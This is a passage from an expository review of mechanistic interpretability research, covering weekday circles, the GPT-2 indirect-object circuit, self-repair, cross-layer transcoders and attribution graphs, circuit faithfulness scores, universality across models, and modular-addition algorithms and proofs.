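Shapes add new kinds of parts to a catalogue that once needed only directions, but they can also remove a lot of detail. If the seven weekdays are unrelated latents, a model that adds one to seven days to any of them needs 49 separate facts, but if they lie on a circle, it needs only one rule for adding angles. For line breaks, ten latents for the character count and ten for the line width would form 100 pairs, whereas a single rotation relates the two curves at every width. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra detail that dictionaries create a "complexity tax", which a known shape reduces.

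The simplification is correct only if the model treats the shape as a whole. Gupta and colleagues tested this for weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B, with checks on two other models. They moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps and measured the effect on later layers. The later layers changed little near each weekday and a great deal between weekdays. A smooth scale would have produced a steadier response.

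They also tested whether the model stores anything between the days. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the representation toward Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues saw such shifts too, but clock times moved the representation by at most about 6°, while neighboring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather moved it about as much as clock times did. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the representation moved toward the center of the circle instead of along the arc between them.

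The weekdays therefore look more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than like points on a continuous ring. Seven latents might describe them well if the description also includes their arrangement. Gupta and colleagues caution that the seven weekday tokens contribute to the stepwise pattern, and that days are a discrete concept. Their result may not apply to character counts, where intermediate values exist and the model uses them.

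Finding these shapes still takes a lot of human work. After making little progress with probes alone, Gurnee and colleagues started from dictionary latents and noticed the curve because several counting latents were active at once. They say that their approach takes a lot of researchers' time and works best for quantities that people already know how to define. Engels and colleagues searched more widely but found few interpretable shapes, and they could not tell whether others are rare or their method missed them. Finding a shape also doesn't necessarily reduce the reconstruction error. Ten latents already reproduced most of the counting curve, so describing it as one object mainly simplifies the part that the dictionary had captured. None of these studies measured how much of the dark matter consists of other shapes.

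## How large and how faithful are the circuits found so far?

Latents and shapes describe what a model represents at some point in its processing, while a circuit must describe how the model gets from a prompt to an answer, which takes several layers and involves the attention heads. The best-known early attempt to find a circuit looked at one behavior of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each.

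### The indirect-object circuit

The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses this task because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The paper measures performance by the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

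The researchers worked backward from the output. They replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution when the sentence has three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit difference fell. Three heads, which they called name movers, stood out. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to. To check the copying, the researchers passed names through the heads' weights. The same name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

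Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure one step further back and found four heads that turn the name movers' attention away from "John". Those four depend on earlier heads, including induction heads, that detect that "John" is repeated. These earlier heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. Two more heads lower the score of the correct name, and Wang and colleagues speculated that these two protect the model from large losses when it is wrong.

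The full circuit has 26 heads, or 1.1% of the total if one counts each head separately at each token. The circuit doesn't break the MLPs into components, although the model can't do the task when researchers ablate every MLP after the first layer.

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's, which is good faithfulness. But a smaller circuit that left out several kinds of head had a logit difference within about 0.1 of the full model's, so faithfulness alone could not show that those heads belonged in the circuit.

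They therefore added a test of completeness. Let F be the average logit difference, M the model, C the circuit and K any set of heads in the circuit. Completeness requires that

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every K. To see why, suppose a model contains two copies of the same circuit and needs only one. Either copy alone is faithful. But if researchers remove the first copy from both the model and an explanation that includes only that copy, the explanation has nothing left while the model still works. The 26-head circuit passed when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. When the researchers searched for the worst K, however, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference.

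The circuit led to a correct prediction about new prompts. Since the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while the rate was 0.4% when the added sentence was about John. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

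### Backup heads and self-repair

One reason for the trouble with completeness is that other heads can take over from the name movers. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, other heads started to copy the name, so the logit difference fell by only 5%. The researchers added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit. Four of them behave much like name movers even without the ablation, but two normally copy the wrong name, and the other two copy both names equally.

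The same thing happens with whole layers. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), researchers ablated one layer of attention heads in a language model and found that a later layer appeared to take over its function. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then measured such self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. They started from a head's direct effect, the amount that its output adds to the correct token's score without passing through later components. Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, but ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2. Then

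self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later-layer heads across models of different families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that no simple rule described it. In some cases the model did better without the head.

Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to the rescaling step before the output, rather than to another component taking over. This step divides the residual stream by its overall size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the other components' contributions slightly larger. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the rescaling then enlarges the remaining 9.5 by 2%. The new score is 9.69, so the ablation lowers the score by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

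Self-repair makes it hard to define the circuit for indirect objects. The circuit could be the heads that perform the task on a normal run, or every head that could perform it. The first list is shorter, but it doesn't predict what happens when researchers remove a part. The second depends on which ablations they try, because each one may bring in other heads. Closer study can also lengthen either list. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traced parts of this circuit and found considerable detail that earlier studies had missed, including details of its redundant paths.

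### Transcoders and replacement models

A head can do many unrelated things, so later work tried to build circuits from latents instead. Ordinary SAE latents are awkward for this because a latent before an MLP affects one after it through thousands of nonlinear neurons, and the size of that effect changes with the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) replaced the MLP with a transcoder, which approximates how the MLP turns its input into its output.

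Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ it computes

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the strengths of that layer's latents, and ŷ_ℓ is the estimate of the MLP's output. E and D are weight matrices learned in training, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Models often strengthen the same feature over several layers, so ordinary transcoders produce a chain of near-duplicate latents. In one case, the cross-layer version reduced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents to latents in the first layer.

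A replacement model substitutes the transcoder for all the MLPs. The largest one for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by testing only prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The match rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original on 98.7% of tokens, but on a narrow set of prompts.

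### How an attribution graph works

To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model so that it reproduces the original exactly. At each layer and token, they add an error node containing whatever the transcoder did not reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. Because these corrections guarantee an exact match, the match is not evidence that the mechanisms are right.

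With those parts frozen, latents affect one another linearly. The influence of latent s on latent t is

A_s→t = a_s × w_s→t

where a_s is the strength of s and w_s→t is the total weight of the paths from s to t on this prompt. Adding up everything that flows into t gives its strength before the threshold. An attribution graph shows these influences, with the prompt's tokens at one end and the predicted token at the other. Error nodes influence other nodes, but nothing in the graph explains where they come from.

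Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. To rank the nodes, they scale the influences into each node to add up to one, multiply these values along every path from a node to the output, and add up the results. They can typically remove nine tenths of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behavior. Hundreds of nodes may still remain, and the researchers group by hand those with similar roles into "supernodes".

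### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorized an association between Dallas and Austin.

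In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. The word "capital" activates latents that promote naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas latents to promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers tested the two-step route by changing latents in the original model. When they inhibited the Dallas latents by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual strength, the Texas latents weakened, but those for naming a capital barely changed. The model then named other state capitals. When they inhibited the latents for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They found latents for California by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they used these to replace the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

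The swap is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state, because a model that had only memorized the pairing of Dallas with Austin would not answer Sacramento. It doesn't verify every connection in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they usually change many latents at once and choose the layer range that produces the largest effect.

Arithmetic allows a sharper test. For 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added the 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The circuit correctly separates the last digit from the rest of the sum but doesn't fully predict the model's answers.

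More systematic tests also gave mixed results. The influence of one latent on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first in the original model. Changing latents had similar effects one layer later in the original model and the corrected replacement (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the effects diverged substantially over further layers. Larger dictionaries made the divergence in the size of the effects worse.

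### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A trained person could often spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually had the overall picture in one to two hours, but testing it took more time. Each graph covers only one output token, so at that rate an answer of 500 tokens would take 500 to 1,000 hours, though much of the work would presumably carry over from one token to the next.

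Some failures come from the dictionary. When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Feature splitting also makes it hard to recognize the same mechanism on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them. The latents became more specific as the transcoder grew. Graphs also omit inactive latents, even though a model may answer because it has suppressed the latents for declining to answer.

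Even a latent with a sensible label may play no part in the behavior being studied. In May 2026, Anthropic described two latents that both fired on a question about the color of grass and both promoted words for green. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other did not change it. The second latent instead affected the color codes used in web pages, where inhibiting it changed the code for green to the code for blue. The two latents influenced different later latents, but this information only modestly helped an AI model guess which of several similar latents would affect an answer.

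Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding is "massive complexity", even in simple contexts. Some of that complexity comes from how a graph describes the model, since it may need several split latents for one role. But they also found parallel routes to the same answer on almost every prompt, and intervention tests confirmed that some of these routes operate separately in the original model.

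### Tracing attention

Freezing attention leaves out the most important step on many prompts. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because information came from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show why the heads attended there, which the older work on induction heads had explained.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. Before the final normalization, a head's attention score is a product of two residual streams, one at the current token and one at the token it may attend to. If each stream is a sum of latents, plus a constant and an error, the score splits into a sum over pairs:

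score = Σ_i Σ_j f_i g_j (d_i · W d_j) + constant and error terms

Here f_i and g_j are the strengths of latents at the two tokens, d_i and d_j are their directions, and W is a table of the head's weights. For "Aunt Sally", the important pairs showed that the heads favor names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the latents for an aunt's or uncle's name from the "Sally" side, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted generic names for aunts.

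Kamath and colleagues also found self-repair. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect, but on fewer than half as many when they prevented the other heads from changing their attention.

The method also uncovered a mechanism the researchers hadn't expected. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, one group of attention heads responds if the two properties fit together, and another responds if they clash. The model doesn't seem to work out the banana's color first and then compare. The same heads help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. On a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the researchers found that heads attend to the option with active "correct answer" latents, but error nodes hid how the model determines that 1945 is correct.

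This extra coverage makes the graphs larger and less general. With 100 active latents at each of two tokens, a single head has 10,000 pairs of latents. Kamath and colleagues also used SAEs at every layer instead of transcoders, so the steps through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

### A bias toward shortcuts

Lange, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that the training of these transcoders favors explanations with too few steps. They built a tiny network that computes

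(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Four neurons in the first layer work out the two XORs:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One neuron in the second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same is true of g and h for the pair c and d, so the second-layer neuron outputs 1 only when both pairs differ.

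The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any second-layer latents. It had learned a lookup table, with one first-layer latent for each of the four input combinations that make the statement true. These latents wrote the final answer directly. Transcoders trained separately for each layer recovered the real two-step method.

This is because the sparsity penalty rises little when an already active latent writes to more layers. The usual penalty depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all the latent's output directions, so writing equally to nine layers makes the penalty three times as large as writing to one, rather than nine. Activating new latents in later layers usually increases the penalty more.

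The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while the per-layer version had roughly the same number in each layer. The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B recites the word "sell" in a common software license. The per-layer graph included general latents for lists of present-tense verbs. Inhibiting these changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a license the researchers had made up. The cross-layer graph had no equivalent latents and suggested pure memorization.

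Lange and colleagues caution that a lookup table is an unusually easy solution when there are only 16 possible inputs, and that nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma. Per-layer transcoders can also be unfaithful. Olah had already described a toy network for computing absolute values in which a transcoder can learn a different mechanism from the original. Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing each layer's output separately, but a reader who tried this on another model saw little change in the distribution of active latents across layers.

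This bias is a reason to be careful about the direct connections from Dallas to Austin in the Dallas example, which are the kind of shortcut the penalty favors. It doesn't undermine the Texas step, because the graph kept that step and the swap confirmed it in the original model.

### Can a score identify the better circuit?

Researchers who search for circuits automatically need a score to choose between candidates. A common one is

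faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is a measure such as the logit difference, C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The result is 0 if the circuit recovers nothing and 1 if it matches the model. The required score then determines the circuit's size. For example, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the smallest circuit that reaches 85%, and a stricter cutoff would generally give a larger one.

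*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, rather than choosing a single cutoff. It also separates two goals that researchers often mix: finding the parts that help with a task, and finding every part that affects it, including those that hurt. The name movers would count under either goal, but the heads that lower the correct name's score would count only under the second.

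A circuit can also depend heavily on the wording of the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used a quick search method to find circuits for the indirect-object task with 5% of GPT-2's connections. The circuit for ordinary two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A score below zero is worse than ablating everything. Since 0.07 is also very low, these results reflect the search method as much as GPT-2.

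Better search won't help if the faithfulness score ranks the wrong circuit higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four search methods, on four language-model tasks. They judged each circuit by how often it gave the same answer as the model on new prompts. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score matched the model less often.

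The researchers think part of the reason is that ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it. A circuit may score well because it tolerates those unusual inputs. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases of misranking, the ranking reversed in 96. The type of ablation also made a large difference. On a task where the model completes a range of years with a later year, they compared altered versions of a circuit that people had identified earlier. The score misranked 4% of pairs when they replaced signals from outside the circuit with signals from other prompts, but 53% when they set those signals to zero.

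Some of this disagreement is expected, because the score compares whole probability distributions while the standard counts only the final answers. The standard also replaces signals outside the circuit, so it doesn't show how the undisturbed model behaves. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on one number. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, applies six kinds of test, including whether a search on different data finds the same circuit. Comparison with chance is a much easier test. All 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) beat each of 100 random sets of connections of the same size.

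### What makes circuits grow?

The strictness of the test has the clearest effect on circuit size, because researchers can vary it without changing the behavior or the model. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym to different degrees and measured the completeness of each version. Completeness here means the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from neither error nodes nor pruned nodes. A graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58, one with 55 scored 0.70, one with 137 scored 0.83, and one with 236 scored 0.87. The last 99 nodes added only 0.04, so a nearly complete account of even one token may be far larger than a useful one.

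Circuit size also seems to depend on the behavior. Geng and colleagues count 24 connections in the published circuit for completing a Python function's documentation, 235 in the one for comparing years, and 963 in the one for identifying indirect objects. But different researchers found these circuits, using different standards and not always the same model. The count also depends on which parts of the model the circuit is built from. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE latents.

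There is much less evidence about the effect of model size. In a first look at the indirect-object task in GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but some of these didn't attend to the names, which suggested a more complex mechanism. For addition, however, Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in their 18-layer model, and it was clearer in Haiku. To find out whether circuits grow with the model, researchers would need to trace the same behavior in models of several sizes, using the same kind of parts and the same required score.

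## Do findings carry over to other models and tasks?

Circuits tend to grow with the model, at least on simple tasks. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits behind four tasks in the Pythia models, a family of open research models that share an architecture and training data. In every case, they built circuits from attention heads and whole MLPs and required them to reproduce 80% of the model's performance. From 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the correlation between model size and circuit size was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task. Yet all the models that learned to identify the indirect object did so in much the same way. Whether an explanation carries over therefore depends on whether one wants to reuse the description of the model's method or the exact circuit.

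The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar data learn similar features and circuits. It combines at least three claims: that two models represent the same features, that they connect corresponding parts into the same circuits, and that they follow the same algorithm, meaning the same sequence of steps. Models with the same features could still combine them differently, and models that follow the same steps could use different parts. How much two models have in common also depends on how differently they were built and trained. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, treat a new random seed as the smallest change, so agreement between seeds gives a rough upper limit on the agreement to expect when the size, data or architecture changes.

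### Induction heads

Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, are the best evidence for universality. They match tokens regardless of what the tokens mean, so they are useful on almost any text with repetition.

That may be why induction heads appear so regularly. In most of the Pythia models, they emerged soon after two billion tokens of training, whatever the model's size. Earlier work had found a range of two to five billion. Their emergence coincides with a sharp drop in the model's error. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes experiments that held parts of a network fixed during training. These traced the sudden change to three smaller circuits that each develop gradually. Models also learn more induction heads than they need, apparently because the spare ones speed up learning.

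Induction heads are also parts of larger circuits, including those that identify indirect objects and those that complete a range of years. Researchers studying a new task can therefore start with a component they already know.

### The same steps in different heads

Tigges and colleagues also followed the indirect-object circuit through training. For each step in the circuit, they compared the effect of ablating the heads assigned to that step with the effect of ablating all the heads that could have contributed to it. The assigned heads generally accounted for over half of the effect, and those that act directly on the answer accounted for over 70%. These figures stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed.

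The heads that carried out the steps changed during training, but a description of the steps would have stayed accurate. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head started copying names after four billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another raised the score of the next item in a series, such as "12" after "11", until a third head took over that role late in training.

Even heads of the same type can affect a task differently in different models. In GPT-2 small, two heads in the indirect-object circuit lower the correct name's score, while in Pythia, heads of this type lower the wrong name's score, which helps the model answer correctly. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found a head with the same helpful effect in GPT-2 Medium, where it was the most important of the heads that act directly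 on the answer. They otherwise reproduced the GPT-2 small circuit with only minor differences.

The main question was whether GPT-2 Medium uses its circuit for copying names on any other task. The model was given descriptions of three colored objects and had to name the color of one, which also requires picking an item from the text and copying it. The most important heads for the two tasks came to 32 in total, and 25 of them were used in both. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets as large as the ones for these tasks would share about two.

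The tasks differed mainly in that the names task used heads that suppress the wrong options, while the colors task used heads that gather information about the object in question. The suppressing heads were also active on the colors task, but they spread their signal over right and wrong colors alike. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make this part of the circuit behave as it does with names, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This is stronger evidence of reuse than the overlap, because a prediction from one task worked on another. But the reuse has limits: the published circuit for completing a range of years shared essentially no heads with the original names circuit.

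Later tests suggest that tasks are a poor guide to which circuits a model will reuse. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task in three models, including the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A circuit for one variant often failed on the other. In all three models, some pairs of indirect-object variants had circuits that each failed on the other variant. But an earlier test of the original indirect-object circuit on reworded prompts found that the model reused it with some extra connections. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews both kinds of result and warns against assuming that circuits will or won't be reused in a new setting. Its own experiments found partial reuse between symbolic and ordinary-language versions of a task. Both versions required a yes-or-no answer, though,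 so the model may have reused only the components that produce the answer.

Reuse can also look weaker in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* searched for circuits for one task using several sets of inputs, then extracted the connections shared by all of a model's circuits. This core alone kept 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest Pythia model, but 14% in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The core still did hundreds to thousands of times better than random connections, and it seems necessary at every size because the rest of each circuit scored zero without it.

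### Do models share features?

The strictest test of shared features compares individual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues ran five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron, they found the neurons in the other copies whose activations correlated most strongly with its own, then subtracted the correlation expected from random mixtures of neurons. The remaining correlation passed their threshold for only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in a Pythia model and about 4% in GPT-2 Small.

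The neurons that did recur were unusually easy to interpret. Some responded to a single letter or to medical text, while others raised or lowered the model's confidence in its predictions or effectively switched off an attention head. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that over 80% of such neurons remained universal at later stages of training, and that ablating them significantly raised the loss. This small set matters, but a catalogue of one model's neurons would be of little help in understanding most neurons in another.

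If features are directions instead of neurons, two models could share features even if most of their neurons don't match. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so both models could contain the same arrangement of directions, rotated in one relative to the other. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports this for models up to the 70-million-parameter Pythia, whose features matched across seeds only after a rotation. If this holds in larger models, researchers could reuse one model's map of features in another after working out how to align it. But a rotation in hundreds of dimensions has many thousands of adjustable numbers and could overfit, so researchers should test the match on text they didn't use to find it.

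Dictionaries raise a similar problem, since a latent in one has no fixed counterpart in another, even when both come from training runs on the same model. To compare models, researchers pair latents that fire on the same text, or measure whether the two sets are arranged similarly overall. Barez and colleagues treat features that recur across models, including those reported by Lan and colleagues in 2024, as evidence for weak universality. They think the evidence for strong universality is less convincing, because it usually rests on overall similarity scores that studies in 2026 found to be fragile.

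Models seem to share far fewer features when their architectures differ. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) studies Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. It reports that only 5% of features transfer between architectures, and that similar-looking features often encode different information.

Evidence that a single model shares latents between languages is more encouraging. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Latents for smallness and opposites were active in all three languages, while other latents determined the language of the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more latents between languages than a smaller model did, which fits with convergence if larger models learn more general features.

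Other evidence is also consistent with a shared core and language-specific parts. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that write code, summarizes earlier findings that models reuse circuits for grammar that languages share and add components for what is unique to each. Neurons specific to one language are concentrated in the first and last layers. When the study compared code models, it found the same ranking by amount of sharing in each, but the amounts differed. A measurement of sharing in one model may therefore not hold for another, even when the general pattern does.

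### Adding on a clock

Modular addition allows a much closer comparison, because researchers can train hundreds of small networks on the same problem. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 gives 1.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, explained how a one-layer transformer does this for p = 113. Like the language models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, the network places each number on a circle, here at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number, called the frequency. It then computes the position of the sum using two identities:

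cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Each possible answer c gets a score of

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is correct. On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The identities give the point (0.87, 0.5), which is at 30°, the position of 1. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbors, 0 and 2, score 0.87, so a little noise could change the result. Adding a second circle with k = 5, where each step is 150°, solves this. The neighbors score −0.87 there, so their total is 0, while the correct answer's total is 2. The best wrong answers, two steps away, now total only 1.

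The network used five such frequencies. A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in its scores, and removing those frequencies reduced its accuracy to chance. Removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same algorithm with other seeds, depths and values of p.

### Clock or pizza?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then argued that small changes to the architecture could produce a different algorithm. The method above, which they called the clock, has to multiply numbers that depend on *a* by numbers that depend on *b*, and attention can do this. When they fixed the attention weights so that the network could only add the two inputs, it seemed to use another method, which they called the pizza.

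The pizza method averages the two points, which usually gives a point inside the circle. For 10 + 3, the average is at 15° and only 0.26 from the center. For 6 + 7, which also gives 1, it is at 195° and 0.97 from the center. The two averages lie on one line through the center, on opposite sides. Doubling either angle gives 30° (195° doubled is 390°), so the network can still recover the answer. The score is

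|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the average's distance from the center, which is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, so the method fails for those pairs. For example, the averages for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the center, although the answers differ.

In a network with fixed attention and p = 59, the scores did depend on the distance between the inputs. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula explained 75%. Accuracy was 33% with that circle and 91% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used no circles. This looked like a serious problem for universality, because if tiny networks find several algorithms for modular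 addition, language models might have a great many for harder tasks.

Later work has weakened that conclusion. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the full scores of a supposed pizza network, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. The network also used circles with twice the frequency, where opposite numbers land on the same point, and these made up for the pizza method's weakness.

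*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single description of both methods. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers that the network treats as similar, and only the correct answer belongs to every group.

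Almost any two methods look alike when described vaguely enough, so it matters whether the general description predicts anything. It predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p, which McCracken and colleagues confirmed in clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs.

In a second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, much the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) analyzed all the neurons of a given frequency together, across hundreds of networks. In a true clock, the combined inputs should lie on the edge of the circle. In the supposed clock networks, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published, they filled a flat disc, as in the pizza networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. A network that received the two inputs side by side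 learned a doughnut-shaped surface, which becomes the disc when flattened.

The networks still differ. Zhong and colleagues had found that the scores depended much more on the distance between the inputs in their pizza network than in their clock network (0.17 versus 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means less dependence). The results also concern only modular addition. But they remove the best-known counterexample to universality, and most of the apparent variety came from describing the networks in too much detail.

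### Explanations as proofs

Explanations of the modular-addition networks had passed the usual tests, yet researchers kept finding things those explanations had missed. A stricter test is to turn an explanation into a proof about the network's performance. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced this approach in 2024. Its premise is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee good accuracy with less computation than it takes to try every input.

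Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied this to networks that combine permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, which make 14,400 pairs of inputs. They built an idealized network from their explanation and calculated how far the correct answer's score exceeds the others in it. They also calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. Where that difference is too small to change which answer scores highest, the real network must be right. The proof ran three times as fast as trying every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The two earlier explanations of these networks gave no useful guarantee.

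Yip and colleagues tested the pizza's hardest step, in which the MLP doubles the angle. Each neuron has its own offset φ, and together the neurons approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle of offsets, and each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve. The approximation's measured error was only 3% to 5%, but without trying every input, Yip and colleagues could prove only that the error was at most 48% to 70%. The proof has to allow for the rectangles' errors adding up in the worst way. In practice they partly cancel, but nobody knew how to calculate the cancellation efficiently. *Compact Proofs* had reported the same problem of small unexplained errors that compound.

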